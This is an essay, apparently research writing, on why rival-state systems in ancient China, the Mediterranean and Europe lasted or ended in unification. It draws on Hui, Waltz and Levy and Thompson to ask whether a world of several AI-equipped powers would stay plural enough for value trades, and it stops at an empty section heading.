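# How long systems of rival states last: Europe, China and Rome, and what they suggest about an order of several AI-equipped powers

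## Why the survival of several powers matters for trade between values

Some regions have held several independent states for centuries, while others have come under a single ruler. In China, rival states fought and negotiated from 656 BCE until 221 BCE, when one of them, Qin, finished conquering the rest. Around the Mediterranean, Rome began as one power among several and came to rule the whole region. In Europe, several states have tried to do the same since 1495, but none has succeeded.

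Scholars disagree about why. Victoria Hui (2010), in *A Dynamic Theory of World Politics*, starts from the oddity that political scientists and historians of Europe take checks and balances for granted, while the Chinese and scholars of China take a coercive universal empire for granted. Yet *Zhongguo*, the Chinese name for China, usually translated as "Middle Kingdom", originally meant the plural "central states".

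Some philosophers argue that the long run will go best if people with different moral aims can bargain with one another, which requires at least two parties with something to offer. If advanced AI arrives in a world of several powers, it therefore matters whether such a world tends to stay divided or to end with one power conquering the rest, as happened in ancient China.

### The terms and the three cases

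A state system is a set of independent states in which each state's security depends on what the others do, so sharing a continent isn't enough to form one. Hui, in *Toward a Dynamic Theory of International Politics* (2004), dates the Chinese system from 656 BCE because the first war involving most of the major powers took place that year. The southern state of Chu had been attacking Zheng, and Qi led a northern alliance to Zheng's aid. For Europe, she follows the political scientist Jack Levy, who dates the system from the French invasion of Italy at the end of 1494 and the Treaty of Venice the next March.

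A system is multipolar when three or more powers of comparable strength share it. For example, *Two's Company, Three's a Crowd* counts three leading powers in the eastern Mediterranean of the third century BCE, in the age of the kingdoms that grew out of Alexander the Great's empire. "Plural" is a looser term for any order with more than one independent power.

Hegemony is one state's dominance over others that keep their formal independence. In China, Qi replaced its rival Wei as hegemon in 341 BCE, but Wei survived as a state. Unification, by contrast, ends the system by bringing all or nearly all of it under one authority, as Qin did in 221 BCE.

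The word "nearly" is needed to include Rome. *The Balance of Power in World History* (Kaufman, Little and Wohlforth 2007), a collection of studies of ancient and non-European systems, treats Rome as the archetype of one empire dominating a whole system, even though Pictish and German tribes and the Parthian Empire stayed outside its control. It thus counts domination over most of a system as enough. The book also places independence and empire at opposite ends of a scale, with hegemony partway along, so a system can move toward unification for a long time before anyone can date it.

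| System | Counted from | Outcome | Years plural |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 656 BCE | Qin unified it in 221 BCE | 435 |
| Mediterranean | No agreed start; three powers in the east in the third century BCE | Rome controlled the whole coast by 30 BCE, when it annexed Egypt | Depends on the start |
| Europe | 1495 | Still plural | About 530 so far |

The last column may be misleading. Other historians usually date the start of the Chinese system to 770 BCE, which means it lasted 549 years, slightly longer than Europe's has so far. Hui prefers the later year because the Chinese states paid little attention to one another before about 659, but anyone who relaxes that test for China should relax it for Europe too. So the table shows that Europe's system hasn't ended, but not that it is more durable.

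Its end date is also debatable. Hui closes her European period in 1815, with Napoleon's defeat, and adds that the system survived another bid for domination in 1945. By then the struggle had spread from Europe to the rest of the world, so the surviving system was no longer purely European. Unification can also be reversed. The Qin dynasty fell in 206 BCE, only fifteen years after it unified China, and the Han dynasty had to reunite the empire.

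### Trade between values

A value trade is a bargain in which parties with different moral aims each give up what they value less for what they value more. For example, Annie cares a lot about recycling and Bob cares a lot about litter, so Bob starts recycling, Annie stops littering, and both think the world has improved. The example comes from *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay by Fin Moorhouse and Will MacAskill for Forethought, a research organisation concerned with the transition to advanced AI. The essay then extends the example to trades over galaxies.

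Suppose most people hold ordinary moral views and would be happy with a common-sense utopia, while a smaller group are total utilitarians, who want the largest possible sum of wellbeing. If the majority takes the Milky Way and the minority takes every other galaxy within reach, each side gets a future close to the best it could have hoped for. According to the essay, this could happen even if one group were much smaller than the other.

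That last claim rests on a difference in how the two groups value additional galaxies. A majority that already has the Milky Way, with its hundred billion stars or more, gains little from a second galaxy, whereas the utilitarians' gain is proportional to the number of galaxies they get. The utilitarians can therefore get the distant galaxies by giving up relatively little in return, such as their own claim on the Milky Way, which the majority does want.

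Tomasik (2013) worked through an earlier version with numbers in *Gains from Trade through Compromise*. Deep ecologists want to keep wild ecosystems as they are, and animal welfarists want to end the suffering in them. Each side has an even chance of winning outright and values victory at 100 and defeat at 0, so the expected value of a fight is 50 for each. In a compromise, the welfarists would remove 60% of the suffering animals, starting with those the ecologists care least about (mostly insects), but keep some of every kind. Tomasik supposes that each side values this outcome at 60, so both would prefer a guaranteed 60 to the fight.

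The same calculation applies to unequal parties. If one side would win a fight with probability *p*, fighting is worth 100*p* to it and 100(1 − *p*) to its opponent, and a deal helps both if it gives each of them more than that. A group with a one-in-ten chance of winning gains from any deal worth more than 10 to it, while its opponent needs more than 90. Tomasik expects such a deal to be generally possible unless the two sets of values are complete opposites, since each side can give way first on what it cares about least. The division of the galaxies is an extreme case, because both sides can get close to 100 at once. He says the stronger side gets more of what it wants in a compromise.

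Moorhouse and MacAskill rely on trade because they think only a narrow range of futures captures most of the possible value, and they don't expect most people to settle on the right moral view and act on it. With trade, a minority with sound values is enough to reach such a future, perhaps one as small as a millionth of the population, provided it has something to bargain with and its aims don't directly conflict with everyone else's.

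Sometimes values will conflict. Two groups that agree worship matters most but disagree about which god to worship have less to offer each other than either has to offer an environmentalist. Some agents would also rather gamble on getting everything than accept a share. Tomasik imagines one for whom the value of a happy brain grows with the square of the matter in it. To this agent, half of all the matter *M* is worth *M*²/4, while a 50% chance of getting all of it is worth *M*²/2, so it fights. Tomasik thinks such agents are rare.

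A more ordinary worry is that very rich groups satisfy their limited wants early and are left with wants that grow in step with their resources. Two such groups may find little to trade, and the groups bargaining over the galaxies are assumed to be very rich. In a short summary of Forethought's *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?*, MacAskill still calls trade the most likely route to a near-best future, but he guesses that the expected value of the future, given survival, is only 5–10% of what it could be.

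### Few rulers, and threats between them

Concentrated power blocks this route because the fewer people hold power, the less likely it is that any of them holds the right moral view. If none of them does, no one can bargain for that view, and it gets nothing.

Having several powers instead of one would raise the chance that some ruler holds a rare view, but the chance would still be small. As a rough calculation, suppose that one person in a hundred holds the view and that rulers are a random draw from the population, which is an optimistic assumption. A single ruler then has a 1% chance of holding it. With five rulers, the chance that at least one does is about 5%. With a thousand independent holders of power, it is close to certain.

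Five dictatorships are only slightly better than one. Most of the gain has to come from states where many people control resources and can spend them on what they believe in. Forethought is concerned with how many people hold power, and the number of states is a loose proxy for that. A single world government with strong protection for minorities might allow more trade than five autocracies would. Separate states do, however, limit how far any one decision reaches. Forethought warns in its essay that a majority may ban things that it has no use for but a minority values, and a ban in one state doesn't apply in the next.

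A surprising number of people who read drafts of the essay thought that even a global dictator, given good enough conditions, would work out what is truly valuable and bring it about. Moorhouse and MacAskill reply that if there are moral facts, they will probably strike most people as alien, and a ruler might learn them without caring or decline to learn them at all. If there are no moral facts, there is no reason to expect different people to reach the same values through reflection, so the outcome depends on what this particular ruler happens to conclude. Nobody knows how alien the moral facts would be, but the point about motivation is harder to dispute, since people often ignore excellent advisers.

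Having several powers also creates a danger of extortion. Suppose Bob cares a lot about the mistreatment of animals and Alice doesn't. Alice can threaten to mistreat many animals unless Bob hands over resources. Whether or not he gives in, Bob will probably think the world is worse than if Alice had never existed.

People with good values may also be less willing to make threats, so they can lose most of what they own to those who will, even if nobody carries a threat out. If somebody does, the damage may be far greater than the resources spent on it would suggest, because on many moral views bad things matter more than good ones, and some bad things may take fewer resources to produce. Forethought isn't confident that all parties would accept a legal order that reliably prevented such threats, or that it would be stable, and says it hasn't studied the subject in depth. This is a real drawback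 of having several powers, since the independence that lets one group refuse a bad bargain also lets its neighbour threaten it.

### What has to last

A system of states can last in the sense that it keeps several members, that a particular member survives, or that the members' shares of power stay steady. Often one of these holds when another doesn't. China still had several states after Yue conquered the state of Wu in 473 BCE, and after three clans split Jin, until then a great power, into Han, Wei and Zhao in 453. Europe also kept several states when the stronger ones partitioned Poland. Shares of power can change greatly even when every state survives. Brandenburg was a badly exploited territory during the Thirty Years' War, and a century later, as Prussia, it prevailed over Austria.

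Formal theory defines stability slightly differently. Ordeshook, Niou and Rose, who published a refined version of balance-of-power theory in 1989, call a system stable when no state confronts the possibility of losing its sovereignty. By that standard, a system in which even one state is partitioned, as Poland was, is unstable, however many powers remain. They speak of resource stability when wealth and power can shift only because some economies do better than others, so shares may change a great deal, but not by force.

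Trade between values requires a plural system, but that isn't enough. Each party to a bargain, or a successor with the same values and claims, must also survive until the other side has delivered. The states that partitioned Poland went on checking one another, but that didn't help the Poles. Similarly, a group that gives up its claim on the Milky Way in exchange for other galaxies gains nothing if somebody else seizes those galaxies, even if the universe stays plural.

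That period could be short. Tomasik thinks the universe would be easiest to divide before anyone sets out to settle it. Afterwards, one round of talks across our local supercluster of galaxies would take about 110 million years, and a civilization in a distant galaxy that had broken the agreement could destroy the inspectors. But an early division helps only if everyone keeps to it after settlement begins.

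Steady shares of power matter less directly, by affecting the terms of the deal and the temptation to break it. Forethought notes that the result of bargaining depends on each party's power and on what would happen without an agreement. Both can change, so a side that expects to grow stronger has reason to wait. Tomasik compares a premature compromise to selling a start-up too early, though he also notes that Groupon turned down $5.75 billion from Google in 2010 and was worth less than that by 2012.

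A side that grows stronger after making a deal has reason to reopen it. Political scientists call this a commitment problem. Both sides prefer the deal to conflict, but it fails because one of them cannot bind itself to keep it once it is stronger. Moorhouse and MacAskill expect that superintelligence could make iron-clad contracts possible, in which case shares of power could change a lot without much harm. Without such contracts, the worry is a partner like Qin, which was weaker than the other great powers before 356 BCE and ruled all of them by 221 BCE.

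## The view that rival states keep one another from dominating

According to balance-of-power theory, a state that tries to conquer its rivals, as Qin did, should normally fail. When one state becomes strong enough to threaten the others, they arm or join forces against it to protect themselves, whether or not they care about the system as a whole. If the theory is right, China and Rome are the exceptions that need explaining, and a world of several powers is fairly safe from conquest by one of them.

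### From Hume's maxim to Waltz's theory

The Scottish philosopher David Hume argued in his essay *Of the Balance of Power* (1752) that the ancients knew the idea of a balance of power. After Athens lost its empire, it supported Thebes against Sparta until Thebes defeated Sparta at Leuctra, and then it changed sides. Hiero, the king of Syracuse, was an ally of Rome, but he sent help to Carthage when its mercenaries rebelled because he thought his own safety depended on Carthage's survival.

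Hume also listed kings who had helped Rome defeat its rivals and so helped bring about their own subjection. He complained that Britain took balancing too far by continuing wars against France long after it could have made peace on reasonable terms. For Hume, balancing was a rule of good policy that governments could ignore or overdo.

Kenneth Waltz, an American political scientist, made a stronger claim in *Theory of International Politics* (1979), arguing that balances tend to form whether or not anybody wants one. His argument starts from anarchy, meaning that no government stands above the states. A state under attack has no police to call and can't be sure what its neighbours intend, so it has to rely on its own strength and whatever help it can find. Waltz also assumes that states want to survive, since a conquered state can't pursue other goals, such as territory or glory.

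A threatened state can respond in two ways. Internal balancing means building up its own strength, for example by raising taxes, enlarging the army or copying a rival's weapons. External balancing means finding allies or splitting the other side's alliance. When there are only two great powers, internal balancing matters more, because no third power is strong enough to change the balance between them. Defense Priorities' *Grand Strategy* (2024), an explainer from an organisation that argues for a more restrained American foreign policy, gives the Cold War as an example. The Soviet Union could field more troops in Europe, and the United States tried to make up for this with better technology, particularly in nuclear weapons.

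With three or more powers, states must also choose sides. Joining the stronger or more threatening side is called bandwagoning, and Waltz expects states to avoid it when they can. A state that helps the strongest power win will then face an even stronger one, with fewer potential allies left.

Stephen Walt, another political scientist, amended this view, arguing that states balance against threats rather than power alone. Eastern European members of NATO, for example, fear Russia more than Western European members do and are more eager to take drastic measures against it. Hui doubts that the amendment changes much, because if powerful states expand whenever they get the chance, power is itself a threat.

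Waltz's mechanism works through negative feedback, in which a disturbance sets off forces that cancel it, as in a thermostat. He wrote that "a balance, once disrupted, will be restored in one way or another". Randall Schweller's *Bandwagoning for Profit* quotes a shorter version from 1988, "success leads to failure". Levy adds that the mere expectation of a coalition can be enough to deter an ambitious state. This is plausible, but it makes the theory harder to test, because a century in which no state tries to dominate could mean either that the deterrent worked or that no state wanted to.

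States that balance against a rival also spend money and lose lives. A coalition that stops a would-be conqueror protects every state, including those that did not join, so each state has a reason to leave the work to others. Political scientists call this buck-passing. A defender of Waltz can reply that fewer states can safely wait as the danger grows, but this assumes that a late coalition can still win.

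### The rising cost of expansion

A conqueror may also exhaust itself even if no coalition forms against it. Robert Gilpin argued in *War and Change in World Politics* (1981) that each further conquest tends to cost more and bring in less. The conqueror has to govern people who resist it, which can drain its own economy. If it keeps expanding once conquests cost more than they yield, it ruins itself.

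The most important of these disadvantages comes from distance. A state's usable power declines as it operates farther from its base, which the economist Kenneth Boulding called the loss-of-strength gradient. Suppose a state has strength *S* at home and loses *c* for every hundred kilometres its army marches. At a rival's capital, *d* hundred kilometres away, it has *S* − *cd* left, so the rival is safe if its own strength is greater than that.

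Say the attacker has a strength of 100, the rival has 60, and their capitals are 500 kilometres apart. If the attacker loses 10 points of strength per 100 kilometres, it arrives with 50 and the rival holds out. If better roads cut the loss to 5, it arrives with 75 and wins.

The protection therefore depends on transport and can shrink. It also depends on where the conqueror's base is. If a conqueror can draw soldiers and taxes from the land it has just taken, its base moves forward and the next campaign starts closer to the target. Gilpin thought conquered land would often be a burden, but Hui thinks it can strengthen the conqueror.

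### A model with three states

R. Harrison Wagner, in *The Theory of Games and the Balance of Power* (1986), and Ordeshook, Niou and Rose, in their 1989 book, used mathematics to study whether selfish states could preserve a balance even if each would conquer the others given the chance. An example with three states shows how the reasoning works.

Suppose states A, B and C have 120, 100 and 80 units of resources, for a total of 300. A side with more than half of the total is certain to win a war and take everything the loser had. If two sides have exactly half each, neither can defeat the other. States care first about surviving and then about having more, and they can transfer resources instantly.

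At the start no state is safe, not even A, because any two can destroy the third. Say A and B threaten C. The only division of C's 80 units they can agree on gives 30 to A and 50 to B, leaving each with 150. Under any other division, one would hold more than half of all units and could destroy its partner.

C can save itself by ceding 30 units to A. This gives A 150, which is as much as it could have got from the war, and it doesn't have to fight for it. The distribution is now 150, 100 and 50, and it freezes there:

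- B and C together exactly match A, so neither side can beat the other.
- B won't help A to conquer C if A is to keep any of the spoils, since A would then have more than half. If A is to keep none, it has no reason to fight.
- The same goes for an attack by A and C on B.
- B is stronger than C but can't risk attacking it alone, because while they fight, A could seize a little from either and become unbeatable.

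C has preserved the system by making the strongest state stronger, which looks more like appeasement than balancing. C also gave up as little as it could, since raising B to 150 instead would have taken 50 units. But C now has much less to offer in any later bargain.

The freeze depends heavily on total strength staying fixed. If A later grows by one unit while the others don't grow, it has 151 against their 150 and conquers both. The freeze also depends on B and C fighting as one state. If poor coordination reduced their combined strength by a fifth, to the equivalent of 120, A would win. Nobody could measure the strength of real armies precisely enough to stop at exactly half the total.

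Every state must also look ahead. B has to turn down a share of C's territory because A would later use its own share against B. A also has to prefer a safe half to a gamble on the whole. Tomasik's agent would prefer the gamble, because the value it gets from resources grows with the square of the amount it holds.

The model shows that selfish states can preserve a balance, but not how often they will. Kim (1992) pointed out in *Power Transitions and Great Power War from Westphalia to Waterloo* that nobody had tested these models against the historical record.

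### Europe's record

Europe provides the best evidence for the theory. In the sixteenth century the main danger came from the Habsburgs. Charles V inherited Spain, the Low Countries and the Austrian lands, and became Holy Roman Emperor, so his territories lay on several sides of France. The French king, Francis I, allied with the Ottoman sultan against him. Charles's son, Philip II of Spain, later had to fight England and the Dutch rebels at the same time. In the Thirty Years' War (1618–48), Catholic France paid Protestant Sweden to fight the Habsburgs, then joined the war openly in 1635.

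Defense Priorities cites alliances between Catholics and Protestants, and later between capitalists and communists, as evidence of how strongly states want to preserve themselves. These alliances also show that states with conflicting values could work together for decades, at least while they had a common enemy.

Two large coalitions fought Louis XIV of France. In the War of the League of Augsburg (1688–97), he faced the Dutch Republic, England, Spain and the Austrian Habsburgs. When his grandson inherited the Spanish throne in 1700, the Dutch, English and Austrians went to war with him again, partly to keep France and Spain from being united. Then, in 1711, their own candidate for the Spanish throne unexpectedly inherited Austria. Britain did not want Austria and Spain united either, which gave it another reason to make peace. The settlement of 1713 let Louis's grandson keep Spain on condition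 that the French and Spanish crowns stayed separate.

A century later another series of coalitions defeated Napoleon, and in the twentieth century coalitions defeated Germany. France and Russia allied against it in the 1890s, and Britain settled its colonial disputes with France in 1904 and with Russia in 1907. All three fought Germany from 1914, and the United States joined them in 1917.

The response to Hitler was much less orderly. The Soviet Union signed a pact with Germany in 1939 and divided Poland with it, and France fell in 1940. The Soviet Union entered the war against Germany only when Germany invaded it in 1941, and the United States only when Germany declared war on it later that year. The coalition won, but two of its main members did not choose when to join, so it is weaker evidence for Waltz than its victory suggests.

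Britain fought in all of these struggles from Philip II onwards. Hans Morgenthau called a state in this position the "holder of the balance", meaning one strong enough to rescue the weaker side and with an interest in doing so. The Channel helped Britain play this role by protecting it from invasion and making it harder for Britain to conquer its neighbours. Britain had no wish to rule the continent, but any state that did rule it might have built a fleet large enough to defeat the Royal Navy. Europe's record is therefore partly due to a rich state just offshore, which other systems may lack.

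The states stayed independent, but their wars were frequent and deadly. According to *The Past and Future of War*, the great powers were at war 95% of the time in the sixteenth and seventeenth centuries. Kim, drawing on Levy's data, gives 680,000 battle deaths for the War of the League of Augsburg and 1,251,000 for the War of the Spanish Succession that followed.

Kim also found that an even balance made war more likely. He measured the strength of the great powers from 1648 to 1815 by their armies, populations and navies, and added the support each could expect from its allies. With other factors held constant, his estimated probability of war was about 34 percentage points higher for equal sides than for the most lopsided match in his data, in which the weaker side had about 15% of the stronger side's strength. His cases overlap, since one large war supplies several pairs of opponents,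 and he treats his significance tests only as a rough guide. Still, this is evidence against the common belief that balancing keeps the peace, though not against the claim that it prevents domination.

A list of famous coalitions drawn up in hindsight leaves out the occasions when one state became very strong and the others did not combine against it.

### How often great powers balanced, on land and at sea

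Levy and the political scientist William Thompson set out to count both kinds of case. They first tested the theory on Europe in *Hegemonic Threats and Great-Power Balancing in Europe, 1495–1999* (2005) and then extended the work to the sea. Both already had the kind of data they needed. Levy had listed the great powers and their wars since 1495, and Thompson had worked with George Modelski on a history of sea power since 1494.

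*Land Powers, Sea Powers, and the Evolution of Balancing* (Levy and Thompson 2007) reports that great powers systematically balanced against land powers that approached hegemony in Europe, but not against leading land powers that were weaker than that. This supports a narrower theory than the one often credited to Waltz, since being the strongest state in Europe wasn't enough to provoke a coalition. By the time the other states did combine, the danger was already large.

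Five centuries of data can give only limited confidence in this view. There were perhaps half a dozen serious bids for hegemony, each lasting years or decades, and Britain opposed nearly all of them. If one or two had gone the other way, the record would look very different.

Parent and Rosato (2015), in *Balancing in Neorealism*, also give less weight to alliances. They find that over the past two centuries great powers typically avoided alliances, but consistently armed themselves and copied their rivals' military advances. This is compatible with the large coalitions against Germany if alliances mostly form late, when war is close or has already begun. It suggests that a state facing a rising rival should expect to rely on its own efforts for years.

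The pattern is different at sea. Modelski and Thompson count a state as a global power only if it has at least 10% of the world's ocean-going naval strength and operates across the oceans. Levy's great powers between 1648 and 1815 include Austria, Sweden, the Ottoman Empire and Prussia, none of which meets that standard. So the state with Europe's strongest army and the state with the largest navy may threaten quite different sets of rivals.

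Levy and Thompson (2010), in *Balancing on Land and at Sea*, found that coalitions against the leading power were common in Europe but much less common in the global maritime system. As naval power became more concentrated, coalitions against the leading sea power became fewer and smaller. Other great powers were more likely to ally with it than against it, and the alliances on its side were larger.

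States fear a strong army much more than a strong navy because an army can occupy their country and replace its rulers. A sea power usually has a smaller army and less reason to use it that way, since its wealth comes from trade. Levy and Thompson observe that the leading sea power has usually been the leading economy too, as the Netherlands was in the seventeenth century and Britain in the eighteenth and nineteenth. Other states may resent its control of markets, but they would resent an invasion far more. In 1915 the English writer Norman Angell used this difference to explain why the world feared German militarism but not British "marinism".

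A strong sea power can also help a state against a dangerous neighbour, give it access to trade, or let it share in the spoils of a war the sea power is likely to win. A land power can offer some of the same things, but a neighbour that accepts its help has to worry about the land power's army afterwards.

The exceptions mostly fit this account. Sea powers threaten one another more than they threaten land powers. England and the Dutch Republic, both sea powers, fought three naval wars between 1652 and 1674. France, Spain and the Dutch Republic, which all had overseas trade and colonies to protect or recover, fought Britain during the American War of Independence.

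*By Land or by Sea* (2025), an essay by a historian of strategy at the US Naval War College, draws a sharper contrast between continental and maritime states. It argues that continental states spend their resources on conquering or intimidating neighbours, while states protected by an ocean can concentrate on getting richer. This understates how much maritime states conquered. Britain ruled India and much of Africa, and the Dutch ruled what is now Indonesia. Levy and Thompson make the narrower claim that sea powers seldom infringed the territory of other leading powers in more developed regions. The British navy posed little threat to those powers, but weaker peoples overseas often lost their independence to Britain.

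### The United States after 1991

The most common objection to balance-of-power theory is that it failed after the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991. The United States was by far the strongest state, but the other great powers formed no coalition against it. Germany, Japan and Britain kept their alliances with it.

Levy and Thompson don't find it puzzling that other states have not balanced against the United States. In their view, the theory's main claims apply to Europe and perhaps to some other self-contained continental systems, but never held at sea. The United States is a sea power that has added air and space power, and an ocean separates it from every other great power. They would therefore expect states mostly to have allied with it, as they had with earlier leading sea powers.

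An explanation devised after the event deserves some suspicion, but this one also fits several centuries in which Britain or the Netherlands led at sea. It fits less well with the events of 2003, when the American army crossed the ocean and overthrew the government of Iraq. Levy and Thompson can answer that the invasion did not threaten the independence of Russia or China. That is probably right, but it would have done little to reassure other small states on bad terms with Washington.

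Some scholars say that other countries did balance against the United States, but by softer means, such as opposing the Iraq war in the United Nations. If that counts as balancing, almost any disagreement does, and the theory becomes very hard to refute.

Others expect real balancing to come with time, and the debate in American foreign policy is partly about whether it will. "Primacists" want the United States to stay dominant globally and think its dominance can be stable. "Restrainers", including Defense Priorities, think that trying to stay dominant overextends the country, encourages its allies to neglect their own defence, and unites its adversaries. Christopher Layne held a similar view in *World Out of Balance* (2011), a debate over Stephen Brooks and William Wohlforth's book of the same name. He argued that the age of a single superpower was already passing, and predicted threats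 to the dollar's position as a reserve currency and steep cuts in American defence spending.

The dollar is still the main reserve currency, and American defence spending has risen again after falling for some years. China's growth fits Layne's broader claim better. China has built up its own forces, which is the form of balancing that Parent and Rosato find most often. It also declared a partnership with Russia without "limits" in 2022, but neither country has promised to fight for the other, so the partnership falls well short of the coalitions against Louis XIV. Nuclear weapons may be part of the reason, since they give both countries a defence that doesn't depend on allies.

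Wohlforth and Brooks offer a more troubling explanation, that a state can become too strong to balance against. If even a coalition of all the others would probably lose, joining one is dangerous and pointless. *The Security Curve and International Politics* considers this view alongside two older ones, that states always have an incentive to gain power and that expansion is often self-defeating. Each could be right at a different level of strength. A weak state becomes safer as it grows, a strong one becomes less safe as others begin to combine against it, and a state that no coalition can match is safe again.

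In the three-state model, that last stage begins when one state holds just over half of all resources. Levy and Thompson find that, on land, coalitions form only when a state is already near hegemony, so the others may have little time to stop it. If the state grows slowly, they have years to arm and find allies, as Louis XIV's rivals did, but a state that grows quickly enough could pass through the dangerous stage before they are ready.

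## The view that domination is as normal as balance: how Qin unified China

Waltz thought ancient China supported his theory. He cited the Warring States period, roughly the last two centuries before Qin's victory, as evidence that states in open competition come to behave alike in any age. For a long time the Chinese states did arm themselves and ally against whichever of them looked strongest, as he would expect, but Qin eventually conquered them all.

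Hui argues that competition between states can end in balance or in domination, and that neither is the normal result. On this view, Qin's unification of China was not a freak event. She made the case in her 2004 article and expanded it in a book, *War and State Formation in Ancient China and Early Modern Europe* (Hui 2005).

### How a conqueror gets past the checks

Hui accepts that hostile coalitions and the rising cost of expansion hold a conqueror back, but she objects that theorists study these obstacles without asking how a determined conqueror responds to them. A conqueror can divide its opponents by making separate deals with them or by attacking one while the others are busy. It can use deceit and brutality, such as bribing a rival's ministers or slaughtering a defeated army. It can also raise troops and taxes through the state's own administration, which Hui calls self-strengthening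 reform.

Dividing opponents can set off the opposite of the self-correcting balancing Waltz described. If one neighbour joins the conqueror or stays out of its way, the conqueror grows stronger, and the next neighbour has more reason to do the same.

Hui puts most weight on reform because it reduces both obstacles. A state with capable officials can raise a bigger army and feed it far from home. It can also tax and conscript the people it conquers, so each conquest helps provide money and soldiers for the next. It needs fewer allies, who would want a share of the spoils and might change sides. Waltz counted similar measures as internal balancing, but a state can also use an army raised for defence to conquer others.

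Arming can weaken a state, however, if it has to rent its strength from other people. Hui calls such measures self-weakening expedients.

| What the state needs | Self-strengthening reform | Self-weakening expedient |
|---|---|---|
| Soldiers | Conscripts from its own population | Mercenaries hired through military contractors |
| Money | Taxes that its own officials collect | Private tax collectors and loans |
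| Administrators | Officials chosen on merit | Men who have bought their posts |

The expedients are quicker to arrange, so a ruler in a hurry tends to choose them. Over time the lenders and office-holders take more of the revenue, and the ruler loses control of the army.

Hui warns against treating any of this as a formula, since the result also depends on how well each side uses what it has. That makes the theory hard to refute, though it does imply that conquests should last when the conqueror has reformed and its rivals fail to unite against it, and should collapse when the conqueror depends on contractors and lenders. But China and Europe can illustrate the theory without really testing it, because she developed it from those two cases.

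### Three centuries of failed bids

Chu was the first to seek domination, but Qi's alliance stopped it in 656 BCE. Qi then fell into internal power struggles, and Jin checked Chu in 632. For most of the next century neither Jin's camp nor Chu's could subdue the other, and they made peace in 546. Wu, to the southeast, captured Chu's capital in 506, but Chu drove it out with Qin's help. Wu had overreached, and its neighbour Yue later conquered it.

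After Jin broke up, Wei, one of its three successors, became the strongest state. Wei attacked Zhao in 354 and Han in 344, and both times Qi intervened and defeated Wei. Qi's own bid for dominance ended in 284, when an alliance of its rivals crushed it.

This looks like a good record for the balance of power, although coalitions don't explain all of it. Jin's own noble clans broke it up, which has little to do with balancing or the burdens of expansion.

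The early hegemons may also have wanted less than Qin did. The political scientist Qi Haixia points out in *Balancing in Ancient China* that all these states had once belonged to a single order under the Zhou kings. Other states expected a hegemon to honour the Zhou king, defend them against outsiders and not annex them at will. By the Warring States period, these expectations had collapsed and states fought to take one another's land.

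It is uncertain how much restraint the hegemons showed. Pines (2016), in *Review of Zhao Dingxin. The Confucian-Legalist State*, praises the sociologist Dingxin Zhao for observing that the warfare of the earlier period was not a ritual affair. But if the hegemons held back, the first three centuries are weaker evidence for balancing, because the coalitions were stopping states that mostly wanted to lead the others rather than abolish them.

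### Qin's reforms

For most of this time Qin was a secondary power on the western edge of the system. Between 419 and 385 BCE it lost important land on the west bank of the Yellow River to Wei. By Hui's count, Qin started 11 of the 161 wars involving great powers (7%) from 656 to 357 BCE, and 51 of 95 (54%) from 356 to 221 BCE.

The change followed reforms that the minister Shang Yang began in 356. Qin removed the nobility from government and appointed officials on merit. It divided the country into prefectures, counties, townships and villages, so that the court's orders reached individual households. It gave land to every registered man and then taxed away nearly everything above subsistence. By one estimate, the burden was almost two-thirds of what a household produced, though Hui notes that nobody has studied the total systematically. Qin also conscripted men from the general population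 and kept an elite professional force alongside them.

Soldiers who fought well could expect land, honours and servants, while those who deserted or surrendered risked torture and death. Pines describes a system of ranks, awarded to brave fighters and hard-working farmers, that replaced the old aristocratic titles. The upper ranks led to government office. Sons could not fully inherit a rank, so each generation had to earn its position from the state.

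Qin borrowed many of these ideas from Wei and other earlier reformers but applied them more thoroughly. Its late start also gave other states some reason to believe Qin when it said it wanted only to recover its place among the great powers.

Rulers across the Warring States had to bargain with their subjects as well as coerce them, as Hui describes in *How Tilly's State Formation Paradigm is Revolutionizing the Study of Chinese State-making*. Peasants got land in return for taxes and military service, and several states published legal codes meant to bind rulers as well as their subjects. The chapter builds on the American sociologist Charles Tilly, who argued that European states grew by preparing for war. In China, war seems to have had this effect sooner and more strongly than in Europe.

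The best evidence of how far Qin's administration reached is part of a county archive that archaeologists found at Liye, in land Qin had taken from Chu. Pines says it shows officials meticulously registering every subject. The Han dynasty, which replaced Qin, kept the same kind of registers, but its local officials seem to have falsified people's sex and age to reduce the taxes they owed. So Qin's control was unusual even by Han standards.

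Good administration also reduced the problem of distance, because Qin could take nearby territory first and supply the next campaign from there.

### Why the other six states did not combine

Qin won 47 of the 51 wars it started. Its victims responded with an alliance only eight times. Qin defeated or broke up five of those alliances, and the three that beat it did not do enough damage to stop its rise.

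The six other great powers were Chu, Han, Qi, Wei, Yan and Zhao. Their diplomats understood the case for uniting the weaker states against Qin, a strategy they called *hezong*. Qin responded with *lianheng*, making deals with them one at a time. Zhang Yi, who worked for Qin, told its king that *hezong* was hopeless because even brothers fight over money.

These six states fought 27 of the 95 great-power wars after 356 BC among themselves, and Qin often attacked while they were fighting each other. Zhao built a new cavalry force in 307 and used it to conquer Zhongshan, a smaller neighbour, and to expand on its northern frontier. In 279, Zhao agreed to make peace with Qin, which was about to invade Chu and didn't want to be attacked from behind. Qin took the western half of Chu, and seventeen years later it attacked Zhao.

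Qi had been the leading power since 341, and Qin did not catch up with it until 288, so it wasn't obvious at first that Qin was the main danger. Qin then encouraged the other states to turn their fear of domination against Qi. After they crushed Qi in 284, Qin was plainly the threat, but by then most of the states that might have stopped it were badly weakened.

A second count had a similar result. For a master's thesis in economics, *A Quantitative Study of Alliance Structures in the Warring States* (2015), Cheng-Tai Hu recorded the alliances among the seven states in each year from 453 to 221 BCE. He found that 146 of those 233 years included a time when no two of the states were allied.

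Alliances also changed quickly. Wei joined Qi and Han in 334, partly for fear of Qin. In 323 it formed a defensive league with Han, Yan and Zhao, which failed to deter attacks by Qin and Chu. The next year Wei sided with Qin. It left that alliance in 319 under pressure from Qi and Chu, and in 318 it joined four other states against Qin. Wei had been in four different alliances in sixteen years, so no state could have relied on it as an ally in a long war.

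Hu's total probably overstates how isolated the states were, especially early on. His main source is the *Shiji*, which the historian Sima Qian wrote more than a century after Qin's victory. Sima Qian complained that the records of Qin's rivals had been lost, and he relied mainly on Qin's own. Hu finds no alliances from 452 to 420 BCE, but Pines notes that a bamboo manuscript, the *Xinian*, describes large wars in the later fifth century that Sima Qian missed. Counts of wars may have the same gap, because wars that didn't involve Qin are more likely to be missing. If so, the six other states fought one another even more than Hui's figures show.

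### The land offer of 312 BCE and the rumour of 247

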